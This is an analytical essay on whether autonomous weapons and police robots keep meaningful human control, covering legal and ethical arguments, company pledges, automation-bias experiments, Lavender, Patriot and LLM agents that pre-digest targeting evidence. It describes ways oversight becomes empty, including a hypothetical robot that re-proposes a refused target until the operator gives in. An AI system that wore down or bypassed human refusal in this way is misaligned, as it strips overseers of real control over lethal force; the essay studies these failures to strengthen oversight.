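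Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary, and as a last resort. The ICRC thinks autonomous weapons would probably be incompatible with those rules. A guard at the depot could shout at the man on the fence and see what he does, and a robot would have to detect when shouting had failed. Crowds are even harder to handle, and Human Rights Watch argues in a report quoted by Common Dreams that nobody could program or train a weapon for every situation at a protest.

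The United States objects that the law of war doesn't require human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a campaign group's account of the UN talks, Britain agreed but said control was essential for complying with the law. Both can be right, because the law requires certain results and judgments, and human control may be the only reliable way to get them at present. If so, the legal argument partly depends on the argument from mistakes, and would weaken if that argument did.

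The dispute affects the wording of any new agreement. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that American delegates refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations called this too weak. Even governments that accept the word "control" can mean little by it. In a United Nations transcript from September, Turkey states for the record that the text shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control.

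Governments could also make the legal reason permanent. The ICRC wants them to ban, "in all circumstances", autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. Its argument is partly about what machines would do in combat, but the ban would stay in force even if the machines improved. In November 2026 the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. They haven't settled whether it will be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). So if a company promises human control only because the law requires it, governments will decide how long that promise lasts.

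### Someone to answer for it

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007), when the US Army was planning to field a "robot army" by 2012. He asks whom we should hold responsible if an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime, and considers its designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself.

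Sparrow argues that none of the three candidates, the designers, the officer or the machine, can justly be held responsible for deaths the weapon causes. The designers built it to make its own choices, and may have warned the army about its limits. The officer sent it into battle but couldn't predict or control what it would do there. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war is fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Others call the problem a "responsibility gap".

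One objection is that the responsibility gap depends on a confused idea of the machine. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* finds arguments of this kind incoherent. It is odd to treat a robot as independent enough to relieve its commander of blame but too mechanical to be blamed itself. If the robot is only a complicated tool, the person who used it should answer for what it does, as a gunner does for a shell that lands in the wrong street.

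Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on autonomous weapons with Scharre and later served in the Pentagon under Biden, takes a similar view. He expects American forces to use more advanced autonomous weapons only when commanders have decided to use force and have legal clearance. In The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*, he says that the last point at which a person is responsible moves, but that under Pentagon policy "human responsibility never goes away". If nobody approves the shot, the person responsible for a death might be the commander who sent the weapon out an hour earlier.

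This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could ever be responsible, but a policy can name a responsible officer without making it fair to punish him. The UN group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), has the same limitation. It states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Sparrow would accept that, but his difficulty is finding a person who deserves the blame. An officer who sent his robot into a village knowing that it often mistook farmers for fighters plainly deserves it. If the robot had passed every test and then shot a farmer for reasons no engineer could reconstruct, blaming the officer seems more like a formality.

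Better machines would make it fairer to hold someone responsible for a weapon, because its behaviour would be easier to predict. Someone would still have to answer for the remaining mistakes, so the demand for answerability doesn't expire, but a commander might be able to meet it without approving each engagement.

### Whether a machine should decide to kill

The argument from dignity applies even when the robot hits the right person. On this view, killing someone can be justified only if somebody has recognised him as a human being and treated his life as a reason not to fire. Software can classify him but can't do either of these things, so a robot that decides to kill him wrongs him, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot him at the same moment.

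In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow develops a version of this for war. He argues that the choice of weapon expresses an attitude to the enemy, and that an autonomous weapon fails to express respect for enemy soldiers or else expresses disrespect. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make the related arguments that nobody can turn moral reasoning into a set of rules, and that machines can't act for the right reasons. The argument about rules may not last, since engineers now train much of their software on examples instead of writing rules, but the argument about reasons doesn't depend on how well the machine performs.

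*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's paper of the same title, argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. It is hard to say, for example, how an artillery crew firing at a map reference shows respect for people it will never see. The respect might lie in somebody having considered who was likely to be there, but a commander who sends a robot into the same area can do that too.

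The argument seems stronger for policing, where an officer uses force against a particular person because of what that person is doing. Even there, it doesn't apply to shooting down a drone, and it's weaker for a pepper ball than for a bullet, though a person may still feel degraded when a machine decides to hurt him.

### The case for letting machines decide

Sparrow considers Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, the most influential advocate of autonomous weapons. Arkin argues that soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong person because they are frightened, angry or exhausted. A robot has none of these problems, and it doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can wait to see whether a man is holding a gun or a shovel. If engineers could also build the laws of war into its software, the robot might obey them better than soldiers do.

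Arkin's argument is about machines that people could build, and it doesn't show that any current weapon meets the standard. His critics answer that robots have trouble recognising what they see, and that applying the rules of war requires reasoning about context. Sparrow agrees with them, and doubts that either "ethical robots" or human oversight would solve the problem.

The US government has made part of Arkin's case at the United Nations. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the United States (2020) argued that taking the technology's opportunities can be as important as reducing its risks. In 2026 an American official went further, saying that human judgment and control in armed conflict "are often flawed, even when legally compliant", according to archived video of the talks quoted by The Spokesman-Review. The official warned against a standard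 that would stigmatise innovation, and American delegates argued that AI could make force more precise.

Human judgment in war is often flawed, as Ramos's story shows. But only a comparison in similar conditions could show that a machine's judgment is better. The American position also relies on human judgment elsewhere. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, finds three arguments in every American intervention: that existing law already demands human judgment where it matters most, that fixed standards would hold back forces whose enemies ignore them, and that accountability stays with people. A government can hold all this consistently if it wants people to use their judgment in planning an attack and machines to carry it out. It then has to explain why flawed human judgment is good enough for the planning.

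Another argument for the machines is that they would spare young people the "moral burden" of killing, as Semafor summarises one philosopher's view. That would benefit soldiers, but the burden probably also makes some of them hesitate before they shoot.

### Conditional and principled promises

A conditional promise depends on a fact that may change, such as how often a machine makes mistakes, while no test result can make a principled promise lapse, because it depends on a view about what people owe each other. One can tell them apart by asking whether the speaker would still make the promise if the machine had proved better than a person. Few speakers have answered that directly, but their reasons often suggest what they would say.

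In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its AI model Claude, Anthropic published a statement with one objection that better technology could remove and one that it couldn't. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", which more accurate surveillance wouldn't change. He writes that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objects to them because today's leading AI systems aren't reliable enough to power them and proper guardrails don't exist yet. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve these systems' reliability. If that work succeeded and someone built the guardrails, the statement's reasons for objecting to autonomous weapons would no longer apply.

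A conditional promise can be honest, and it may be the right one for a company that thinks the weapons could save lives. But Amodei doesn't say how reliable the weapons must be, or who would measure their reliability. Without a stated threshold, a company with a product to sell can decide for itself when they are reliable enough.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, takes the opposite position. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* (July 2026), he called machines that take lives without human control "morally repugnant" and said "Some decisions must remain forever human". He also said that in policing humans must decide "and answer", which adds the argument from responsibility. A company that promised human control for his reasons couldn't get out of the promise by publishing good test results, though it could still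 break the promise or get new owners who disagreed with it.

Clearpath Robotics is harder to sort. This Canadian maker of uncrewed vehicles had 56 employees and several military customers in August 2014, when it pledged not to make armed robots that take humans out of the loop. It was thought to be the first company to do so. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy drafted the open letter, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) reprints. The letter grants that a computer might make fewer rash decisions under fire. It then gives several reasons against such weapons anyway:

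- Computers won't be able to check targets and judge proportionate force "in the foreseeable future". This reason can expire.
- A robot wouldn't have the moral sense to refuse an inhumane order. Better aim won't help with this, and a robot that carries out bad orders more accurately could be worse.
- Owning such weapons may lead people to value human life less. Reliability could strengthen this reason, since an army would presumably use a weapon that works more often.
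- Clearpath sees no compelling justification for the technology to exist. That could change if the weapons turned out to save many lives, but it would take more than a working machine.

Gariepy's recent comments sound more conditional. "The technology is not ready yet," he told the newspaper that interviewed Horowitz. "They fail in unexpected ways." He asks people whether they would let a robot manage all their email. Some would already say yes, which shows the risk of basing a promise on what machines can't do yet. When someone asked him in 2014 how far off weapons that decide for themselves when to fire were, he said, "We can do it right now, with parts I bought off the Internet" (Robohub, *This military robotics company vows to never make a killer robot*, 2014). The two remarks are compatible, because people can build a weapon that fires by itself long before it is fit to use. A short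 newspaper quotation doesn't prove that he has given up his other reasons.

Clearpath's public commitments have broadened. Gariepy defended the pledge at a UN side event in 2015, according to The New Atlantis (2015), and in 2017 he and his co-founders signed a joint letter from AI and robotics companies urging the UN to act. The 2014 pledge covered only potentially lethal force used without a human decision, so Clearpath could still build a robot with a gun that a person fires. In 2022 the company also signed the open letter against arming general-purpose robots, which rules out adding such a gun to most of its products.

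### A robot that makes half the mistakes

Suppose a police force tests an armed robot that decides by itself when to shoot, and it wrongly shoots 10 people in 10,000 confrontations, while trained officers wrongly shoot 20 in the same number. A company that had promised to leave the decision to a person would then have to say which of its reasons for that promise it meant.

Someone who relies on dignity would still reject the robot, even though ten more people would be wrongly shot. People also accept preventable deaths in other cases, such as when they forbid a surgeon to kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five others, but the comparison isn't very close. Someone who might meet either the officer or the robot, and who cared mainly about not being shot by mistake, would choose the robot. A company that bases its promise on dignity needs an answer for that person, and it isn't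 obvious what the answer would be.

The demand for answerability gives a less absolute result. Investigators know whom to question after each of the officers' 20 wrongful shootings, but they may have only a log file after the robot's 10. If the police chief set the robot's limits, knew its error rate and agreed to answer for what it did, Horowitz would probably say that human responsibility had only moved earlier. Sparrow could reply that the chief answers for a policy, but nobody answers for the decision to shoot this particular man. That seems true, but I doubt it would persuade many people to accept 10 more wrongful shootings.

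Police law requires each shot to be necessary, so a department couldn't use the robot's good average record to excuse an unnecessary shot. The robot might also have to meet a stricter standard than officers do, since it can't claim that it feared for its life. If it met that standard, the remaining legal question would be whether a person has to judge that a shot is necessary, and legislators could decide that either way.

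If the test was fair, the argument from mistakes now favours the robot over the officer. The result might not hold in places unlike those in the test, or with people who have learned to fool the cameras. If police sent the robot to twice as many confrontations because no officer was at risk, it would wrongly shoot 20 people instead of ten. The ten people wrongly shot might also come mostly from one group. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that biases in such systems could disproportionately harm people of color, women and people with disabilities.

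Even with a fair test, the force would have a third option: the robot could propose each shot and an officer could approve it. If she stopped four of the ten wrongful shots and one bystander died because of the delay, she would be well worth keeping. If she approved everything the robot proposed, she would add only the delay. Whether to keep her therefore depends on how many of the robot's mistakes she would notice in the time she has.

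## When an approval is a real decision

Suppose a military targeting program proposes 1,000 targets over several months, and 50 of them are wrong. One operator rejects 80 per cent of the wrong targets and approves the other 10. Another rejects 20 per cent and approves the other 40. Both operators are in the loop because every engagement needs their approval, so a company that promised human approval has kept its promise in either case.

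Counting refusals doesn't distinguish good operators from bad ones. The first operator is cautious and might also refuse 95 of the 950 correct targets, for 135 refusals in all. A third operator, who ignores the screen and refuses every fifth proposal, makes 200 refusals and looks stricter. But he refuses only about 10 of the wrong targets, no more than the second operator, along with about 190 of the correct ones. A person adds judgment only if she is more likely to refuse a wrong target than a correct one, and checking this requires knowing which targets were wrong.

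### What an operator needs besides a button

The depot's operator can't check the patrol robot's "intruder" label before approving a shot unless she has information that doesn't come from the program that produced the label. A confidence score of 94 per cent comes from the same program and may repeat its mistake. She could learn from the raw video, the staff rota or a call to the gatehouse that the man at the fence is the night electrician. She also needs time to use these sources, and a prompt that expires after ten seconds doesn't leave time for a call that takes a minute.

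She also has to be competent, which includes knowing how the program tends to fail. If it often mistakes people carrying ladders for people climbing fences, someone should have told her.

The person approving the robot's actions also needs the authority to refuse without being penalised. A manager can take that away without changing the robot, for example by demanding a written explanation for every refusal but not for approvals. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) makes a similar point about armies. If an army's procedures call for more trust in a program than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation, not from a bias in the soldier at the screen.

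An operator may also feel less responsible for a shot she could have vetoed than for one she approved. Kahn and colleagues note that psychologists have found people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. This tendency favours restraint when the robot needs her approval to fire, whereas with only a veto she lets it fire by doing nothing. Nobody seems to have tested this on armed robots, but it is a reason to prefer approval to a veto even when the operator has plenty of time.

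Finally, the machine has to obey her refusal. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, give a medical example in which a program must let a doctor who disputes its diagnosis change it, and must then use the changed version. A patrol robot could fail this test without firing against orders. It could drop the proposal when its operator refuses, lose track of the man for a moment, and propose him again five seconds later as a new target. After the sixth prompt she might give in. A refusal has to apply to that man for some fixed time, and every robot in the yard has to follow it.

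Axon's promise about its Taser drone specifies who presses the button and whether that operator is authorized to, but not what the operator can see, how long they have to decide, or what happens to them if they refuse.

### Theories of meaningful human control

Human control that involves more than pressing a button is usually called "meaningful human control". According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to the United Nations talks. The term still has no agreed definition and is not part of the law of war.

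Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, worked out a detailed account in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an act if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions, which apply to the people and the machine together:

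- Tracking: what the system does has to follow the relevant human moral reasons, and change when those reasons change.
- Tracing: at least one person who designed or used the system has to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

The patrol robot can fail either condition even with a human in the loop. It fails the tracking condition if the man puts up his hands and it still fires because the operator approved firing on him two minutes earlier. It fails the tracing condition if nobody taught the operator what the "intruder" label means and the robot's designers never thought about electricians.

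A robot could also meet both conditions with nobody at the screen. If it reliably held fire whenever a decent guard would have, and its owner understood its limits and answered for it, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could count it as under meaningful control. But no person would have decided whether to use force on the man. Their account sets a higher standard for the quality of control than the loop terms do, but it is less strict about when a person exercises that control. A company that promised "meaningful human control" in their sense would not be promising that a person always decides.

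The tracing condition also addresses Sparrow's worry that nobody deserves the blame for what an autonomous weapon does. If the weapon's actions can't be traced to a suitable person, it isn't under meaningful control, so on this view nobody should use it. The tracking condition is harder to apply, because people disagree about which moral reasons a weapon should follow and no test covers all of those reasons.

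*Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter on military robots by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), offers a more practical version. It draws on two earlier reviews to list four elements that most definitions share: operators are trained and get clear information from the system; they have the means and time to intervene; the system is predictable, reliable and thoroughly tested; and someone is accountable for it from design to disposal. An engineer could check most of these. But the operator's information comes from the system itself, which doesn't help her when the system is wrong, and the list leaves out her freedom to refuse.

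Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "command". They think it is paradoxical to build autonomous machines and then limit them so that a person can control each action, especially when an enemy may cut the link. Their model is mission command, which most Western armies say they follow. A commander sets the purpose and limits of an operation and trusts subordinates to choose how to achieve it. A machine would likewise act on its own within the commander's intent. An earlier version, by Kate Devitt, used instructions written in advance for a range of situations, like the directives patients write in case they later can't speak for themselves.

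Armies already work this way with people, and nobody expects a general to approve each rifle shot. But when a general delegates to a sergeant, a person still decides whether to shoot someone and can refuse, whereas no person makes that decision when he delegates to a machine. Mission command also depends on trust between commander and subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues include a table that marks mutual trust as inapplicable to machines and gives "Yes and No" for understanding, intent, orders and initiative.

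Command may be a sensible way to run a reconnaissance robot, but for a weapon it would let a company say that humans remain in command while the machine chooses whom to hit. In the patrol robot example, the owner who switches the robot on at ten and goes home is commanding it.

### Random advice about whether to kill

The theories assume that a person who has the chance to judge will use it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight grey pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again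 and chose whether to fire a missile.

Each person did this twelve times and never learned whether an answer had been right. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot told them that it could be wrong and that the final choice was theirs.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
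| Went against their first answer when choosing whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer was right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, people whom the robot contradicted did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and a plain machine that responded through a text box still changed people's answers 65.1 per cent of the time. A label on an operator's screen could presumably change an operator's answer too.

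Still, participants had some reason to follow the robot. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, they couldn't look at the symbol again, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is half sure and can't check may reasonably listen to a partner who seems more capable. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was capable, and they had no results to check that assumption against.

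The experiment therefore shows how well approval works as a check when the operator has no independent information. It doesn't show how a trained operator with a live camera feed would behave, and Holbrook and colleagues write that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures. Participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than "civilian" to "enemy", so they weren't simply obeying the robot.

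### Aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a task that people could check themselves to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each person looked at drawings of aircraft for ten or seven seconds and used the shape of the wings and tail to say whether they belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser then made a recommendation, and the person could change their answer. The survey varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its recommendation was right.

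The researchers were looking for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. They describe some earlier work, including Mary Cummings's 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids, as too narrow because it left out AI, covered only aviation or used restricted samples.

People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. Holding other factors constant, the estimated rate of switching to agree with an AI was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. People who got every practice round wrong later switched more than 25 per cent of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 18 per cent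 for those with a perfect practice score.

These figures count every switch, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure influence more than error. They also come from ordinary members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defended this by arguing that the soldiers who identify aircraft are fairly junior, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else.

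In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

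Both rates are far below those in the drone experiment. The studies count different things, since Holbrook and colleagues looked only at rounds in which the robot disagreed, but the main reason is probably that people could check the machine by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

Studies of lay volunteers may therefore overstate how readily soldiers defer to a machine, by a factor of about two on this task. It's less clear that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit and took the survey three years after the public did, when more people had used AI. They also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for that and the gap remained, but they say they can't prove that training caused it.

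Cadets are also a poor substitute for operators. They spent about 12 minutes on a survey, and nobody would die if they were wrong. An operator might do worse in the ninth hour of a shift, or better after years of experience. The advice the cadets received was also wrong about half the time. A real targeting program would be right far more often, which makes its mistakes harder to catch. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate program than with one whose accuracy varied. In the 1,000-target example, an operator might see nineteen correct proposals for every wrong one.

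People can also trust a machine too little. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, about the same rate as the public, though this counts everyone who kept their first answer, including people who felt sure of it. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner after they rejected, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system's correct identification of the plane.

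### Advice about values

All of these tasks had a right answer. Decisions to use force often also involve value judgments, such as how much danger to civilians is acceptable, and an adviser can sway those too. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. At the end, each cadet used a five-point scale to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The assistant then advised them to minimise total deaths, which here meant sacrificing the civilians.

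Thirty cadets changed their choice after hearing the assistant's advice. The share was 49 per cent among those advised by the robot and 48 per cent among those advised by the human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, which was to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

The groups were small, and no group answered three times without advice, so it's hard to say how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway. Some may also have had good reasons to change them. Still, if a person's view on how many civilians may die depends on which message arrived last, whoever writes the messages has a large share in the decision. The human assistant had the same effect, so replacing the machine with a staff officer wouldn't solve the problem.

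### Lavender

Evidence from real wars is scarcer and harder to trust. The best-known case is Lavender, a program the Israeli army has used to recommend targets in Gaza. Press reports claimed that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army denied the reports.

If the claim is right, reviewing 1,000 targets at 20 seconds each would take about five and a half hours. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a name matches a file, but not to judge whether the file is accurate.

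Kahn and colleagues think that the reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, but they say so only in a footnote, which relies on a later article in *The Washington Post*. In their account, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders had decided to accept. That would be a different problem, and perhaps one at least as serious. If commanders lowered the program's threshold so that 100 of its 1,000 proposals were wrong instead of 50, an operator who caught 80 per cent of the errors would let 20 through instead of 10, even though she was working as carefully as before.

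So the number of seconds spent on each approval doesn't settle how much control the officers had. We would also need to know what each officer opened and read, how often officers refused, and how many of the people they approved as targets turned out to be civilians. The army is best placed to know this, but outsiders can't check its denial any more easily than the original claim.

### Remedies at the screen

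Training is the remedy that armies and companies mention most often. The West Point results are encouraging, partly because the cadets considered whether an adviser had been tested. They switched nearly twice as often when told it had finished testing, while matched members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. But the nine-country results suggest that a little knowledge of AI can make people more trusting than none. If that holds for operators, a brief introduction to the software could do harm. Training would have to cover the program's failures, ideally including cases that fooled earlier operators.

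Test cases planted among the real ones would show whether the training had worked. A manager could slip ten false targets into an operator's queue, with a block to prevent anyone from firing on them. The first operator in the 1,000-target example would probably reject about eight of them and the second about two. The manager would learn this before a strike instead of from an investigation afterward. The false targets would have to resemble the program's real mistakes, because obvious errors are easy to reject. They might also keep operators alert by making the program look less reliable than it is, though operators could then reject more of its correct proposals.

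A third approach makes people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the recommendation only when the operator asks for it. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. Their own results give some reason to doubt that such measures are enough. Participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and could take as long as they liked, yet most gave it up when the robot disagreed. They might have deferred even more without committing first.

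Delay alone has the same weakness. Thirty extra seconds help if the operator can call the gatehouse, but help little if the operator can only keep looking at the same box. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs prompt people to question a program's output and check it independently, and that poorly designed explanations can increase misplaced trust.

That makes independent sensors the most promising remedy, although the evidence for them is indirect and comes mostly from comparing the aircraft task, which people could check, with the drone task, which they couldn't. At the depot, the second source might be a thermal camera with its own display, or a guard with binoculars. It has to reach the operator separately, because if the program combines the thermal image with the others and shows her the result, she has only one source again.

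Many armies are moving towards that kind of combination because it saves work. According to Kahn and colleagues, American units using Maven, a targeting program that combines data from many sources, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The larger cell would have included people who noticed when a report didn't fit.

### When software interprets the evidence first

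In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that the next generation of software, agents built on the large language models behind chatbots, could leave even a careful operator with little to decide. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, uses tools to carry them out, checks the results and tries again until it determines that the goal is met.

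In one of her examples, a commander says that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. Older software could look only for what somebody had programmed or trained it to look for. The agent can decide that the colour of the hostage's clothes matters, search every camera for it, send a drone for a closer look and report which truck most likely holds the hostage. It can also settle conflicts between sources, such as when a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy".

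Davidovic identifies four abilities that make these agents useful, and argues that each one moves part of the judgment away from people:

- Initiative: the agent chooses what to investigate and when to ask a person.
- Interpretation: it decides what ambiguous evidence means, and also what its own rules require.
- Pursuit of goals: it translates the commander's intent into smaller goals, and may change the intent on the way.
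- Memory: it reads new evidence in the light of past cases that the operator may know nothing about.

She then argues, roughly, that human judgment must at a minimum be an important part of the explanation of why a weapon hit one target and not another. In her view, analysing and combining the evidence is often the most important part of that explanation. If an agent does this work, what the agent did mostly explains the choice of target, and the judgment of the person who approves the strike explains too little of it. She concludes that armies can't justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage a battle when lives are at stake, at least for the foreseeable future.

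One objection is that people exercised judgment when they built and tested the agent. Davidovic replies that the agent changes its plans as circumstances change, so its designers' intentions may explain very little about a particular strike. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She doubts that anyone could follow so many rapid choices without a second AI, whose summaries would also involve interpretation.

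She also considers the objection that a person still sees the evidence at the end and makes the final decision. The strength of this objection depends on what the person sees. Suppose the agent reports that the hostage is probably in the second truck, so the third one is safe to attack. The officer can still make a real decision if she can open the original pictures, see which readings the agent discarded and notice that the blue patch might be a tarpaulin. If she sees only a map with a red marker and a paragraph of explanation, she is in much the same position as the participants in the drone experiment, and the fluent explanation may make her more confident than they were.

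The argument may also imply that a general who reads a staff summary has stopped exercising judgment, which few people believe. Commanders have always relied on staff who decided what to show them. Davidovic could answer that human analysts did the interpreting, so human judgment still explained the outcome. That is a fair answer to her question about the whole chain, but it helps the general less, because a staff officer can mislead him as easily as a program can. He can, however, question the officer about what she left out, and other officers who read the same reports may contradict her.

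It is unclear how soon this will matter. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, Anduril's system for combining sensor data and directing drones and weapons, but she found no public evidence that it is built around a language-model agent. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, the Pentagon's innovation unit offered $100 million in prizes for software that lets people direct groups of uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

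A company that supplies such an agent could keep the approval button and meet the literal terms of its promise, even while its software selects the evidence, interprets it and writes the question that the operator answers. To test how much the operator still decides, a buyer could plant a false target in the raw sensor data before the agent processes it, then check whether the operator has any way to notice.

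## How speed, jamming and numbers press on human approval

Even an operator who has good evidence and is free to refuse can't approve anything if a fast target leaves her no time to answer, jamming cuts her radio link to the robot, or a large fleet has too many other robots waiting for her. Engineers can get around all three problems by letting the robot fire without her. Whether they need to depends largely on what happens if the robot holds fire. If the depot's patrol robot gets no answer, it can keep the man in view and wait, and the likely harm is that a burglar gets away, whereas a missile may hit a warship if its gun waits for approval.

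### Guns that can't wait for an answer

The Phalanx Close-In Weapon System is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships have carried since 1980. It fires at missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx can by itself search for a target, evaluate it, track it, shoot at it and check whether it has been destroyed. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the Navy, Kunstmann (2025) writes that Phalanx was meant to respond faster than people can.

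Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying towards it at 300 metres a second, so that it will hit in 20 seconds. The ship's defensive gun needs some of that time to aim and fire, and it has to destroy the missile far enough away that the wreckage doesn't hit the ship. An operator might have five seconds left, which is enough to press a button but not to investigate anything. *Last line of defense*, a page by RTX, which makes the Phalanx gun, describes how a Phalanx stopped a Houthi cruise missile that was seconds from hitting USS Gravely, with more than 300 sailors on board.

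An article in War on the Rocks, a defence site, argues that a weapon sometimes works better without a human in the loop, and gives the guns that defend ships as an example. That seems right for these guns. People still make decisions about them, but earlier, when they switch on the automatic mode and limit what the guns may fire at.

The Navy applied this arrangement to only some of the gun's targets. The Block 1B version can also fire at helicopters and small boats, and it has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before firing. A small boat takes longer to arrive than a missile, and it may be civilian.

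### Twenty-eight air defence systems

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines how decades of automation in air defence have affected the people who supervise it. It catalogues 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 countries have operated, and studies several cases in which crews shot down the wrong aircraft. Five of the short-range systems can reportedly go from detecting a target to engaging it in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

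Bode and Watts argue that armies gradually handed machines the decision to fire. Each software update gave the machine another task, until the operator was watching the weapon instead of controlling it. She then has too little to do on most days, too much in a crisis, and less practice at the judgments she is supposed to check. They call the result "meaningless" control and think governments have come to accept it as normal without debating it.

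To avoid this, they say, an operator has to understand the system and the situation well enough to question the machine's choice before it fires. Six seconds gives the operator little time to do that.

The response times describe how fast a system can act in automatic mode, which may be faster than most engagements require. Some of the information comes from manufacturers, who have reason to advertise speed. Bode and Watts also acknowledge that they can't see the armies' rules of engagement, under which a crew may rarely use a mode that its system has. Because they looked most closely at accidents, their study can't show how often supervision worked. However, the argument about gradual change doesn't depend on the exact figures, and the American Patriot system supports it well.

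### Patriot in 2003

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory, worked on the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a missile shield built for nuclear war, in which shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake would have been a minor concern. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with instructions not to use the automatic mode. From 1988 it upgraded the system to shoot at ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. Crews switched the automatic mode on in the 1991 Gulf War.

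Patriot's apparent success made the Army trust it more. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode, but the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Human control failed in quite different ways in the two cases.

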